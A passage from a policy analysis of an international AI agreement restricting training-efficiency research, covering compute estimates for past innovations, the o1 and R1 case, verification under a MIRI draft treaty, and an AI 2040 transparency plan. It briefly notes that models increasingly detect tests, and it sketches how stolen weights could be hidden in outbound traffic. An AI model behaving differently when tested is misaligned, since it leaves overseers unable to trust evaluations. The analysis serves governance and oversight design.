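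Barnett lists several reasons why his totals may be too low. Papers seldom report failed experiments, later researchers often spent much more to confirm that an idea worked at scale, and the closed laboratories publish nothing he could count. But researchers with few chips would probably waste less, because they would run smaller trials and stop the unpromising ones sooner. The study also leaves out everything after pretraining.

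The innovations that took little computation are mostly old and therefore already public. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10^21 FLOP, and seven took more than 6×10^22, or at least six weeks on 16 H100s. Barnett finds that the computation behind an innovation grew 2.5× a year, excluding the nine innovations that took negligible arithmetic. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The methods parties would be trying to protect are therefore likely to be harder to rediscover than one would expect from his headline figure.

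### When small trials mislead

A laboratory also has to find out whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one. Scher cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who said in 2025 that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Others, like the transformer, gain more at large scale than a small trial would indicate. A non-party with few chips can therefore build its one large training run around an idea that fails, or drop a good idea because the trial was too small to show its value. Chip limits would slow testing methods more than inventing them, and large tests are also easier for the parties to detect.

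DeepSeek shows how much a strong laboratory can do without the best chips. According to figures in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), it trained V3 in about a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta needed for its largest Llama 3.1 model. It used H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market as a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Even so, DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

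V3 also drew largely on foreign research. It used 17 of the innovations Barnett lists, and his table attributes 11 of them to sources outside China and five to DeepSeek itself. Barnett suspects that even five is too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. If foreign researchers had kept those 11 innovations to themselves, DeepSeek would have had to find them independently or do without. It might well have found some, but nobody can tell from V3 how long that would have taken.

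### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models are the best recent example of a result that a developer announced without the method. OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the post announcing it, disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Two graphs showed o1's scores rising with more of this training and with more time to think. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a single attempt, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought as examples but, partly for competitive reasons, did not show users the ones o1 produced for them. It gave no details of the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored answers.

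DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model less than ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method, which was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave V3's base model mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. This alone raised the score on the same exam from 15.6% to 71%, and further training took R1 to 79.8%, about level with the latest o1. The paper also describes two more elaborate approaches that had not worked, so readers could avoid trying them.

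Four months passed between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's publication of a full recipe with R1. This shows that a strong laboratory can move quickly once it knows that something is possible and roughly how. It does not show how long DeepSeek would have taken without the announcement, or how long OpenAI had already kept its method secret. In November 2023, 14 months before R1, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which many people take to be a forerunner of o1. DeepSeek also had a head start, because it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1.

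The dates don't rule out copying either. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately for R1, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included answers written by OpenAI's models. Copying o1's reasoning directly would have been difficult because OpenAI hid it. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released a reasoning model trained with a similar method in the same week as R1. That makes independent discovery more plausible, though both companies had the same hint.

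The case also shows that small trials can mislead. In a fuller account published through *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reports that it first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, without meaningful improvement on the exam. The method worked once the starting model was larger and better. A non-party that could train only small models might have tried the right method and given it up. The reinforcement learning took only about 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3, but it needed a model like V3 to start from.

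### How far the followers trail

Recent estimates put the best Chinese and open-weight models between four and eight months behind the American frontier. They use different measures:

- CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI placed it about eight months behind on a suite of benchmarks.
- In October 2026 Epoch AI compared open and closed models on a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier.
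- A Mozilla report gives a gap of four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, gives the gap as around 3% in performance, the lowest on record. A percentage like this doesn't translate into months, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test.

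None of these figures measures rediscovery alone, because a follower may also have caught up by reading published papers, hiring, distilling the leader's models or adding chips. The comparisons also cover only released models, so a leader that holds back its best model is further ahead than they show. With those reservations, if the total gap is about eight months, that is a rough upper limit on the lead that commercial secrecy has given over strong followers. Secrecy would delay followers more under an agreement that kept them from adding chips.

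A gap of several months can also matter little for a particular danger if the model that is behind is already capable enough to cause it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Closed models may do this better.

### States with little AI research

The discussion so far concerns China, but most states are in a very different position. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Almost any government could buy the eight H100s that sufficed for many of Barnett's innovations, but most would have much more trouble finding people who know which experiments to run, or enough chips to test the results at scale.

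Withholding know-how may therefore delay states with weaker laboratories more. Suppose two non-parties would each need two years to reach a capability with full access to the parties' progress, and the parties withhold half of it. One has strong laboratories that find each withheld method after six months, so secrecy delays it by three months. The other never finds them, so secrecy delays it by two years, eight times as long. In practice, the second state would also be slower to apply public methods, so it would probably start further from the capability.

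Money can make up for some of the difference. The United Arab Emirates had little AI research when its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 40B in 2023, yet the model briefly led a well-known ranking of open models. The institute trained it on 384 rented Nvidia chips, partly with researchers from the French company LightOn, and used a version of the published transformer design. Falcon shows how far a newcomer can get with open methods and foreign help, but it is little evidence of what that newcomer could have found alone.

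All of this assumes that the states with strong AI research have joined the agreement. If China stayed outside and kept publishing, states with weaker research could learn the methods from its papers.

### AI systems that do the research

A state that lacks experts may soon be able to use AI models instead. The most direct measurement of how well the models would do is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a benchmark that tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results once somebody has set the problem. Its eight AI research tasks are kept secret so that models can't train on them. A sample task left out of the benchmark is typical of efficiency research. In it, the model must choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages.

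The model under test only proposes experiments. A single second model writes the code for every attempt and runs it on one H100, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt may use 40 hours of computation. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding model. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline, and a model that matched its score in half the computing time would have a multiplier of 2.

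The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores, regardless of how much computation they used, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

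Forty hours on one H100 is about 1.4×10^20 FLOP, more than three times what the transformer paper used, so the benchmark covers experiments of a size that has mattered in the past. A multiplier of 2.3 would let a non-party with eight H100s do in one year what would take a comparable expert more than two years on the same hardware. The non-party would still need a large cluster to test a large model. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computation holds back frontier research.

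Jaffe and Sherburn give several reasons to expect AI to help less in real research. Their tasks come with a quick and reliable score. When they withheld the score from two models on four of the tasks, the multipliers fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was real. None of the models' 540 submissions contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human submissions, and some useful efficiency gains come from tuning and combining known components. A non-party might get those gains from AI well before it got an invention as important as the transformer.

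Another benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing rediscovery. It gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the field's broad directions but fell far short on the concrete approaches. Unlike a state's laboratories, the models could not run experiments to refine their ideas. The value of a secret method usually lies in the concrete approach, so current models alone would probably not make most secrets worthless.

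The trend matters more to an agreement that has to last for years. If the parties withhold half of all progress and a non-party's human scientists need two years to find each withheld method, secrecy delays the non-party by a year. If using AI systems as researchers cuts the two years to six months, the delay falls to three months, even without leaks.

The parties must therefore also restrict access to models that can do research. A non-party with such a model and enough chips needs fewer experts, foreign recruits and spies. Scher's list of ways to support restrictions on research includes measures to prevent the development and spread of these models. He points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. The parties would have to guard the weights, stop open releases and keep foreign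 customers from using hosted models for AI research.

States may not have long to restrict the release of such models. If open-weight models trail by six months in research skill, as they do in cybersecurity, and the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, the best downloadable model has about a quarter of the multiplier of the leader, Opus 5.5. That would be about 0.6, a little over half as efficient as the best human expert, at a small fraction of the cost. Six months later, on the same trend, anyone could download a model with Opus 5.5's current multiplier. This extrapolation is rough, but an openly released model stays available, so a later agreement could only keep its successors from spreading.

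## What the treaty text would say and how compliance could be checked

Governments that wanted to keep efficiency know-how from outsiders would have to agree on what research to restrict, who settles doubtful cases and how to catch a party that cheats. The November 2025 MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues covers these questions mainly in Article VIII, which defines restricted research, and Article IX, which deals with checking. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first two members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and its Research Controls division would handle the research restrictions.

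### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers four areas of research:

- training methods that would bring general-purpose AI much closer to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task), or dramatically cut the computation needed to develop it
- ways to train a model across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or to evade the limits on training
- better manufacturing of AI chips
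- better designs for AI chips

Most efficiency know-how concerns training methods. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities. The rules can also extend beyond neural networks, because another approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

The Research Controls division classes each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Parties must stop prohibited research but may continue controlled research if they monitor it and let the division review it. The division also answers researchers' questions about the boundaries and can move them, much as an American agency decides from day to day which nuclear information is secret. Without the power to move boundaries, the definitions would soon go out of date, but officials could also use it to outlaw research that was legal when a scientist began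 it.

Paragraph 4 covers the spread of know-how. A party must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long because a company in one country could employ a researcher in a second who operates chips in a third. All three governments would then be responsible, and each would carry out the duty through its own export-control and secrecy laws.

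The paragraph does not mention controlled research. A laboratory that found a moderately useful method in a monitored project could still teach it to a non-party, unless the division reclassified the work or national law prohibited the transfer. Article VIII also does not address methods that companies were already keeping secret when the agreement began. Publishing one would arguably count as sharing prohibited research, but neither research article requires companies to protect such methods from theft.

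The draft therefore relies mainly on stopping research, with secrecy about results only as a backup. This makes sense for a halt, because stopping the research delays a non-party as long as perfect secrecy would. But a treaty meant to contain know-how effectively would need another clause to protect unpublished methods developed before the halt.

### A hard case from mathematics

OpenAI's recent results on matrix multiplication are a good test of these definitions. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and most of the arithmetic in training a neural network consists of multiplying matrices. The ordinary method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*^3 multiplications. Over decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*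 (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave a step-by-step version. On 24 November OpenAI released a partly computer-checked proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this result contradicts a long-held conjecture that the work could grow only slightly faster than the number of entries.

The largest Llama 3 model uses matrices with 16,384 rows, and multiplying two square matrices of that size in the ordinary way takes 4.4 trillion multiplications. According to ifeng's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's manuscript puts the minimum for any method at *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices of this size, that is about 1.5 billion, so the theorem does not rule out a nearly 3,000-fold reduction.

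It does not supply one, though. An exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices and leaves out any constant factor. If a method took a million times *n*^2.25 steps (an invented figure), it would take fewer steps than the ordinary method only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, and a single matrix of that size would fill about 20,000 terabytes. The exponent also excludes the time that chips spend moving numbers in and out of memory. A method from 1969 has an exponent of 2.81 and much less overhead, yet AI developers still mostly use the ordinary method because their chips run it efficiently. ifeng notes that OpenAI's result concerns a theoretical model of computing and does not directly speed up existing chips. No published test appears to show a practical gain.

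Under Article VIII, a reviewer in October would probably have cleared the new method as pure mathematics. An engineer who later turned it into fast code for AI chips might be doing prohibited research, although the same code could speed up weather forecasts, and by then the method would be public. The reviewer could have blocked the method as a precaution, but the agreement would then restrict pure mathematics for a benefit that might never come. Restricting only the working code seems better here, because turning the method into an efficiency gain takes so much difficult engineering. That rule would work poorly for an idea like attention, which a good engineer can implement within days.

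A practical version would also weaken the draft's thresholds, because they count operations. If it cut the arithmetic in training tenfold, a model that used to take 10^24 FLOP would take 10^23, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train it in 73 days. The parties could avoid this particular problem by counting the operations that the ordinary method would have needed.

A more serious difficulty is that an unreleased model produced most of these results while OpenAI was testing it on about 4,000 open research problems. ifeng reports that the public collection had grown to 730 manuscripts, and that each selected result took computation equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The Research Controls division would have received hundreds of papers that no scientist had proposed in advance, from an already trained model. The draft lets parties keep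 using existing models with fairly light checks, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that using them did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That is no longer a safe assumption, so an agreement today would also have to monitor what models are asked to do.

### Agencies, interviews and approved methods

Article IX requires each party to have a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to what the treaty restricts, punishes violations and runs a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. A scientist who accidentally found a much cheaper way to train a model would report it through that system instead of posting a preprint. The agency would then contain the discovery and share the report with the Research Controls division.

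For international checks, the draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, possibly with an official from the researcher's own government present. The division could also track where people with relevant experience work and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

The people involved are few enough to interview regularly. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names in the contributor lists of six leading models and, after allowing for companies that publish no such list, estimated a total of about 5,000. About a dozen full-time teams could give each person a half-day interview every year. Interviewing all of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take about 160 teams. Knowing whether they were telling the truth would be much harder.

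The draft requires permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would also check that these runs use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. With such a list, the parties would not have to describe every dangerous idea in advance. The list would reveal nothing new if it contained only methods that are already public. A company that wanted approval for an unpublished method would have to show it to the inspectors.

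The list makes a secret discovery less useful, because the discoverer cannot apply it in any large monitored data centre. But the discoverer could still use it on a small cluster. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5×10^23 FLOP in a year, so with a secret method ten times as efficient, they could train a model as capable as one that previously took 5×10^24 FLOP. OpenAI used about that much compute to train gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025. A state outside the agreement could use the method on all of its chips, since no inspector would visit them.

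### Twenty-eight ways to check

The draft leaves most verification details open. In June 2026 Scher followed it with a list of 28 measures that could give governments confidence that others are obeying restrictions on research.

| Target | Measures | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small groups that keep quiet |
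| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Projects that nobody declares |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Chips that nobody has found |
| Spread of models and know-how | 3 | Security for methods and data, limits on models that can do AI research | Whatever has already leaked |

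Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects, and governments already have experience with both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI scheme could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The MIRI draft includes asylum and voids any confidentiality agreement that would stop someone from reporting a violation.

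Scher prefers automated checks for organisations that declare themselves. An AI system could read all of a company's code and experiment records and alert a human inspector only when it found a possible violation. He also thinks examining training runs for new methods would be especially valuable, and the draft's approved list would allow this.

Making the research a crime would deter most people even before inspections began. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. One per cent of 20,000 researchers would still be 200 people, about as many as DeepSeek credits for its V3 model, but they would be scattered, short of chips and unable to recruit openly.

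He is less hopeful about keeping existing methods from spreading. Better security would delay rivals at first, but the secrets are often small, other states may already have some of them, and open research may be only several months behind. Inspectors can return to a declared laboratory every month, but they have no way to confirm that a non-party still lacks an idea. The parties would therefore have to treat their lead in methods as temporary and plan for its end.

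Scher worries most about secret data centres, because a covert project will need only chips once AI systems can do most of the research. Monitoring those systems should at least raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

### A club with a shared list

The parties could instead continue their research and share the results only among themselves. They would stay ahead of any non-party, and their scientists could go on working. But they would constantly have new secrets to guard. Inspectors would also lose one of their simplest tests, because they could no longer treat a new method as evidence of cheating.

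From 1950 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to communist countries through a similar arrangement, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Its members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and applied them through their own laws, without a treaty. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could veto.

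COCOM members agreed to withhold the same technology from communist states, but they did not have to share it with one another. Norway could therefore help enforce a ban on advanced machine tools without learning how Japan made them. Each member still depended on the others' enforcement. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which American officials believed helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had misdescribed the machines to get an export licence.

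Know-how was harder to list than machines. In 1976 a Pentagon panel argued that the United States should worry less about individual products and more about the skill needed to design and make them. Congress later ordered the Defense Department to list critical technologies. The first version ran to hundreds of pages and was classified, so it was of little use to most exporters. A list of secret training methods would have the same drawback.

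The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better model in one respect, because its members include Russia and China as well as the United States. It formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. It publishes lists of nuclear and dual-use items, and members tell one another when they refuse a sale, so a buyer can't simply go to another supplier. Members scrutinize the technology for a listed item as closely as the item itself, with exemptions for public information and basic research.

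The group also found a practical way to track know-how after a sale. Its 1978 guidelines required a state that imported uranium enrichment technology to accept inspection of any plant of the same type that it built within an agreed period. Nobody had to prove that the new plant used the imported knowledge. Later guidelines favour "black box" sales, in which the buyer can run an enrichment plant but not copy it. AI companies already do something similar when they sell a model's answers without revealing how they trained it, although distillation lets customers copy some of the model's abilities.

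Neither arrangement would transfer easily to training methods. A list can name the parts of a centrifuge without explaining how to make them, but naming a simple AI technique may reveal most of the secret. Use of a new training method would also be harder to detect than uranium enrichment, because it runs in an ordinary data centre rather than a distinctive building.

### New members and inspectors

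If the club shares its methods among members, they become harder to keep secret as it grows. Each new party removes a possible rival and brings its scientists under the rules, but it also adds people who know the secrets. Suppose 30 people in each party know a method, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking it, the invented figure used earlier. A leak becomes more likely than not after about 11.5 years with two parties, and after a little over two years with ten.

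Some states might also join to learn the shared methods and then leave, and no party could take those methods back. Scher and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which a state becomes a party, builds a chip industry and withdraws, so they restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. It would be safer to follow COCOM and share only the list of what to withhold. New members would then need some other reward, such as the right to buy AI chips and run them under supervision, which the MIRI draft offers its parties.

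A halt avoids most of this problem because ordinary parties never need to see one another's methods, but inspectors do. To tell whether a laboratory is using a new technique, someone has to read and understand its code. Under the MIRI draft, the auditors would come from the United States and China. A Chinese auditor at OpenAI or an American auditor at DeepSeek might learn things that laboratories in their own country would want to know.

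The draft does not fully resolve this conflict. Under Article IX, the Research Controls division should keep sensitive information out of its reports as far as possible. But Article X, which covers intelligence and inspections, requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China unfiltered. A French or South Korean company could reasonably fear that an audit would reveal its methods to two stronger competitors.

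If governments could not inspect one another's laboratories, each would wonder whether the others were hiding a breakthrough, and might start a covert project of its own in case they were. Article X allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory.

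Inspections are difficult even when the companies being inspected cooperate. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice*, written by a staff member of METR, describes METR's recent review of risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It had to show in advance why each question mattered, so it could not simply ask the companies to describe their training. For months, only a few of its staff could discuss all the answers. During one exercise, an employee spent three weeks working with a company's confidential information and could not tell his manager what he had found. These companies had volunteered, and rival governments would presumably be more guarded.

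Automated review could reduce the exposure. Scher suggests that an AI inspector might report only that some code contains a new training algorithm, without describing it. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a foreign government that the inspector has read all the code, or that a programmer cannot fool it. Outsiders could also test finished models for unexplained improvements without revealing the methods. But models can increasingly detect tests, so a surprising score could justify only a closer look.

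### Openness about everything but the weights

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, would give up most of the secrecy. It published its plan on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Both governments would monitor how companies use their chips and limit the pace of progress, and nearly all the research would be public.

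A supplement from the project, *ai 2040 transparency plan*, explains how this would work. Companies would do their research and training in special data centres under American and Chinese monitoring, and run finished models for customers in separate centres. Anybody could read the research code and documents, or buy computing time and run experiments on the latest models. The weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay inside, hidden even from the companies' own researchers.

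To protect the weights, the plan caps the information leaving a research data centre at about one megabyte a second and copies all of it to a public record. The cap alone would not be enough, because a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in 12 days, but the public record would make such a transfer easy to notice. If the thief hid the weights in 1% of the traffic, the transfer would take more than three years.

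The supplement compares this design with three others and gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. The last column of the table applies those guesses to the earlier example, in which a non-party has a hundredth of the necessary computation, methods improve 10× a year, and half of that improvement comes from the parties.

| Design | What leaves the research sites | Share that leaks | Lag |
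|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% | 2.4 years |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and researchers who come and go | 47% | 2.7 years |
| Algorithmic security | Finished weights, which go only to secure data centres; researchers may not leave | 14% | 3.5 years |
| Ban on large-scale research | No new methods | None | 4.0 years |

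By these figures, confining researchers to a sealed site would delay the non-party by only 1.1 years more than publishing almost everything. The guesses are weak evidence. The project's staff say they are not security experts, and they do not specify how long the leaks would take. Secrecy would also cause a longer delay if the parties produced more than half of all progress. But the comparison suggests that secrecy has to be very strict to cause much delay.

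The project accepts that open research would help covert projects. Its main answer is for the two governments to directly restrict how fast companies improve their methods, so that there are fewer new ones to leak. This slowdown could matter more than secrecy. If the parties' own methods improved at a quarter of the usual pace, on a log scale, the lag under total transparency would rise from 2.4 years to 3.4, about the same as under algorithmic security without the slowdown.

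Openness might slow the search for better methods, because a company would have less reason to look for one if its competitors could use it at once. The supplement gives the example of models that reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers consider such models dangerous, but each company has some incentive to develop them in case a rival does. If all research were public, no company would gain a lasting advantage by going first. But much of the field's past progress came from people who published freely.

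The project chose openness chiefly because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. When methods are secret, governments must rely on advice from the companies they are supposed to regulate. If everyone can see the research, academics and competitors can challenge a company's safety claims, and millions of people can look for violations. But companies might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them publicly. The METR employee writing in Planned Obsolescence would like total transparency, but points out that companies would lose very valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China, and expects governments to settle for outside audits.

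Countries that can all see a dangerous method may still disagree about whether to ban it. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. American experts want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue until China gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that countries sign agreements so that they don't have to resolve every dispute by threats, and doubts that either government would accept a plan without a procedure for such cases. A reply from the plan's side welcomes suggestions for a better structure but maintains that openness would be an improvement even without one. The MIRI draft does have a body to decide which research is forbidden. But its Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China, so the two presidents would probably still have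 to settle any serious disagreement between them.

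## What restriction costs the parties' own science

Scientists in the party states also use the methods an agreement would withhold. They build on one another's results and check them for mistakes. Nobody has measured what they would lose under an AI agreement, but economists have studied earlier cases where governments made inventions secret or cut scientists off from colleagues abroad.

If the agreement is meant to slow AI down, losing research on cheaper ways to train models is part of the purpose, and it also leaves fewer methods to leak. The parties to such an agreement should worry mainly about losses in other work, such as medicine and AI safety.

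### Fewer ideas to build on

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25. It lifted nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to measure how secrecy had affected later invention. Gross compared each secret patent with ordinary patents of the same type and year, and checked whether later patents cited it.

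Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive later citations than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, so secrecy probably caused the difference. The damage to later invention was mostly temporary. Three or four years after the filing date, inventors built less on the long-secret inventions, but the gap then faded.

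The effect on firms lasted longer. Those with the highest share of secret applications tended to leave the affected fields, and this was still visible in 1960. Small firms without a government customer reacted most strongly. The secrecy orders also delayed sales. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about 10% of those from other patents.

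The secrecy worked, at least against ordinary readers. Gross found that technical terms from the secret patents became common in other patents and in books only after 1945.

An AI company would lose less than Du Pont did, because it can sell a model without revealing its training methods. Small companies and universities would probably move to unrestricted topics, as small firms did in the 1940s. That shift would be a success for parties that wanted to halt efficiency research, since a few years of secrecy orders kept firms out of a field for about 15 years.

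During the First World War, Allied scientists and those of Germany and its partners stopped receiving one another's journals on time and meeting at conferences, and after the war the Allies boycotted scientists from the former enemy countries. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to its pre-war work did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the new research rather than unwilling to cite it.

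Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the other camp with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. The biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than the biologists' record would suggest. The result held without chemists, who did the most weapons research. Losing access to the top 1% of papers did at least twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%.

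If AI is similar, even a narrow control could do considerable harm to the parties' own science. Two innovations account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, so a board that withheld only the few best methods would withhold much of what other scientists need.

The 30% figure doesn't apply directly to frontier companies. They already hide their methods from one another for commercial reasons, so a restriction wouldn't take away access to rivals' methods they have never seen. Universities and the developers of open-weight models are closer to the biochemists of 1914, because they still depend on published work. DeepSeek, for instance, took most of the catalogued innovations in V3 from abroad.

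### Duplicated work

When researchers can't see what others have done, some of them repeat it. Starting in November 2000, a new American law made most patent applications public 18 months after filing, instead of when the patent office granted the patent. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) counted how often examiners objected to later applications because an earlier patent already covered the idea or made it obvious. Using three methods, it found that the earlier disclosure reduced duplicated claims by 2.9% to 14.3%.

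Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) studied the same law in *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers* and say it brought publication forward by about two years. Knowledge spread further between inventors. Overlap fell between patents in closely related areas and rose between those in more distant areas, as one would expect if direct competitors moved on to something new and people in other areas picked up the idea.

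These studies measure the effect of a delay in publication, but AI companies may never publish a method, so duplication in AI could be worse. It might not waste much computation, though. If four other companies each had to repeat the experiments behind multi-token prediction, one of the more compute-intensive innovations in Barnett's catalogue, together they would use about 1.5×10^24 extra FLOP, or 0.3% of the largest training run known in mid-2026. That estimate excludes researchers' time and failed experiments, which may well use more computation than the successful ones.

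### Lost colleagues

The best recent evidence comes from worsening scientific relations between the United States and China. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that lasted until 2022. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, also began investigating scientists in 2018, largely for failing to disclose foreign support. Both measures made it riskier to work with Chinese colleagues, though neither banned it.

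*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer papers relative to the others, and their citations fell by 10.1%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

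By July 2021 the disclosed NIH investigations covered 214 scientists. Even if all of them had belonged to the larger group and stopped publishing, they would account for a fall of only about 0.6%, assuming their output was typical. Most of the decline must therefore have come from people nobody had investigated. In interviews, scientists described losing NIH money and Chinese students, and being less willing to start projects with China.

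*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers science and engineering more broadly, including computing. The study matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked with people from other countries. Those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others, and the departures were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. Many switched topics, which helped them recover some funding, but not in the most sensitive fields. Switching would probably help AI researchers just as little if the whole subject came under suspicion.

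The harm also reached people with no link to China. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers of Chinese ethnicity in the United States became 8–11% less productive, and that students of Chinese ethnicity became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. These changes began around 2016, before most of the formal measures, so Flynn and colleagues attribute them mainly to perceived hostility. A party that drafted its restrictions carefully might therefore still suffer this harm if its politicians described foreign researchers as spies.

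#### What China lost

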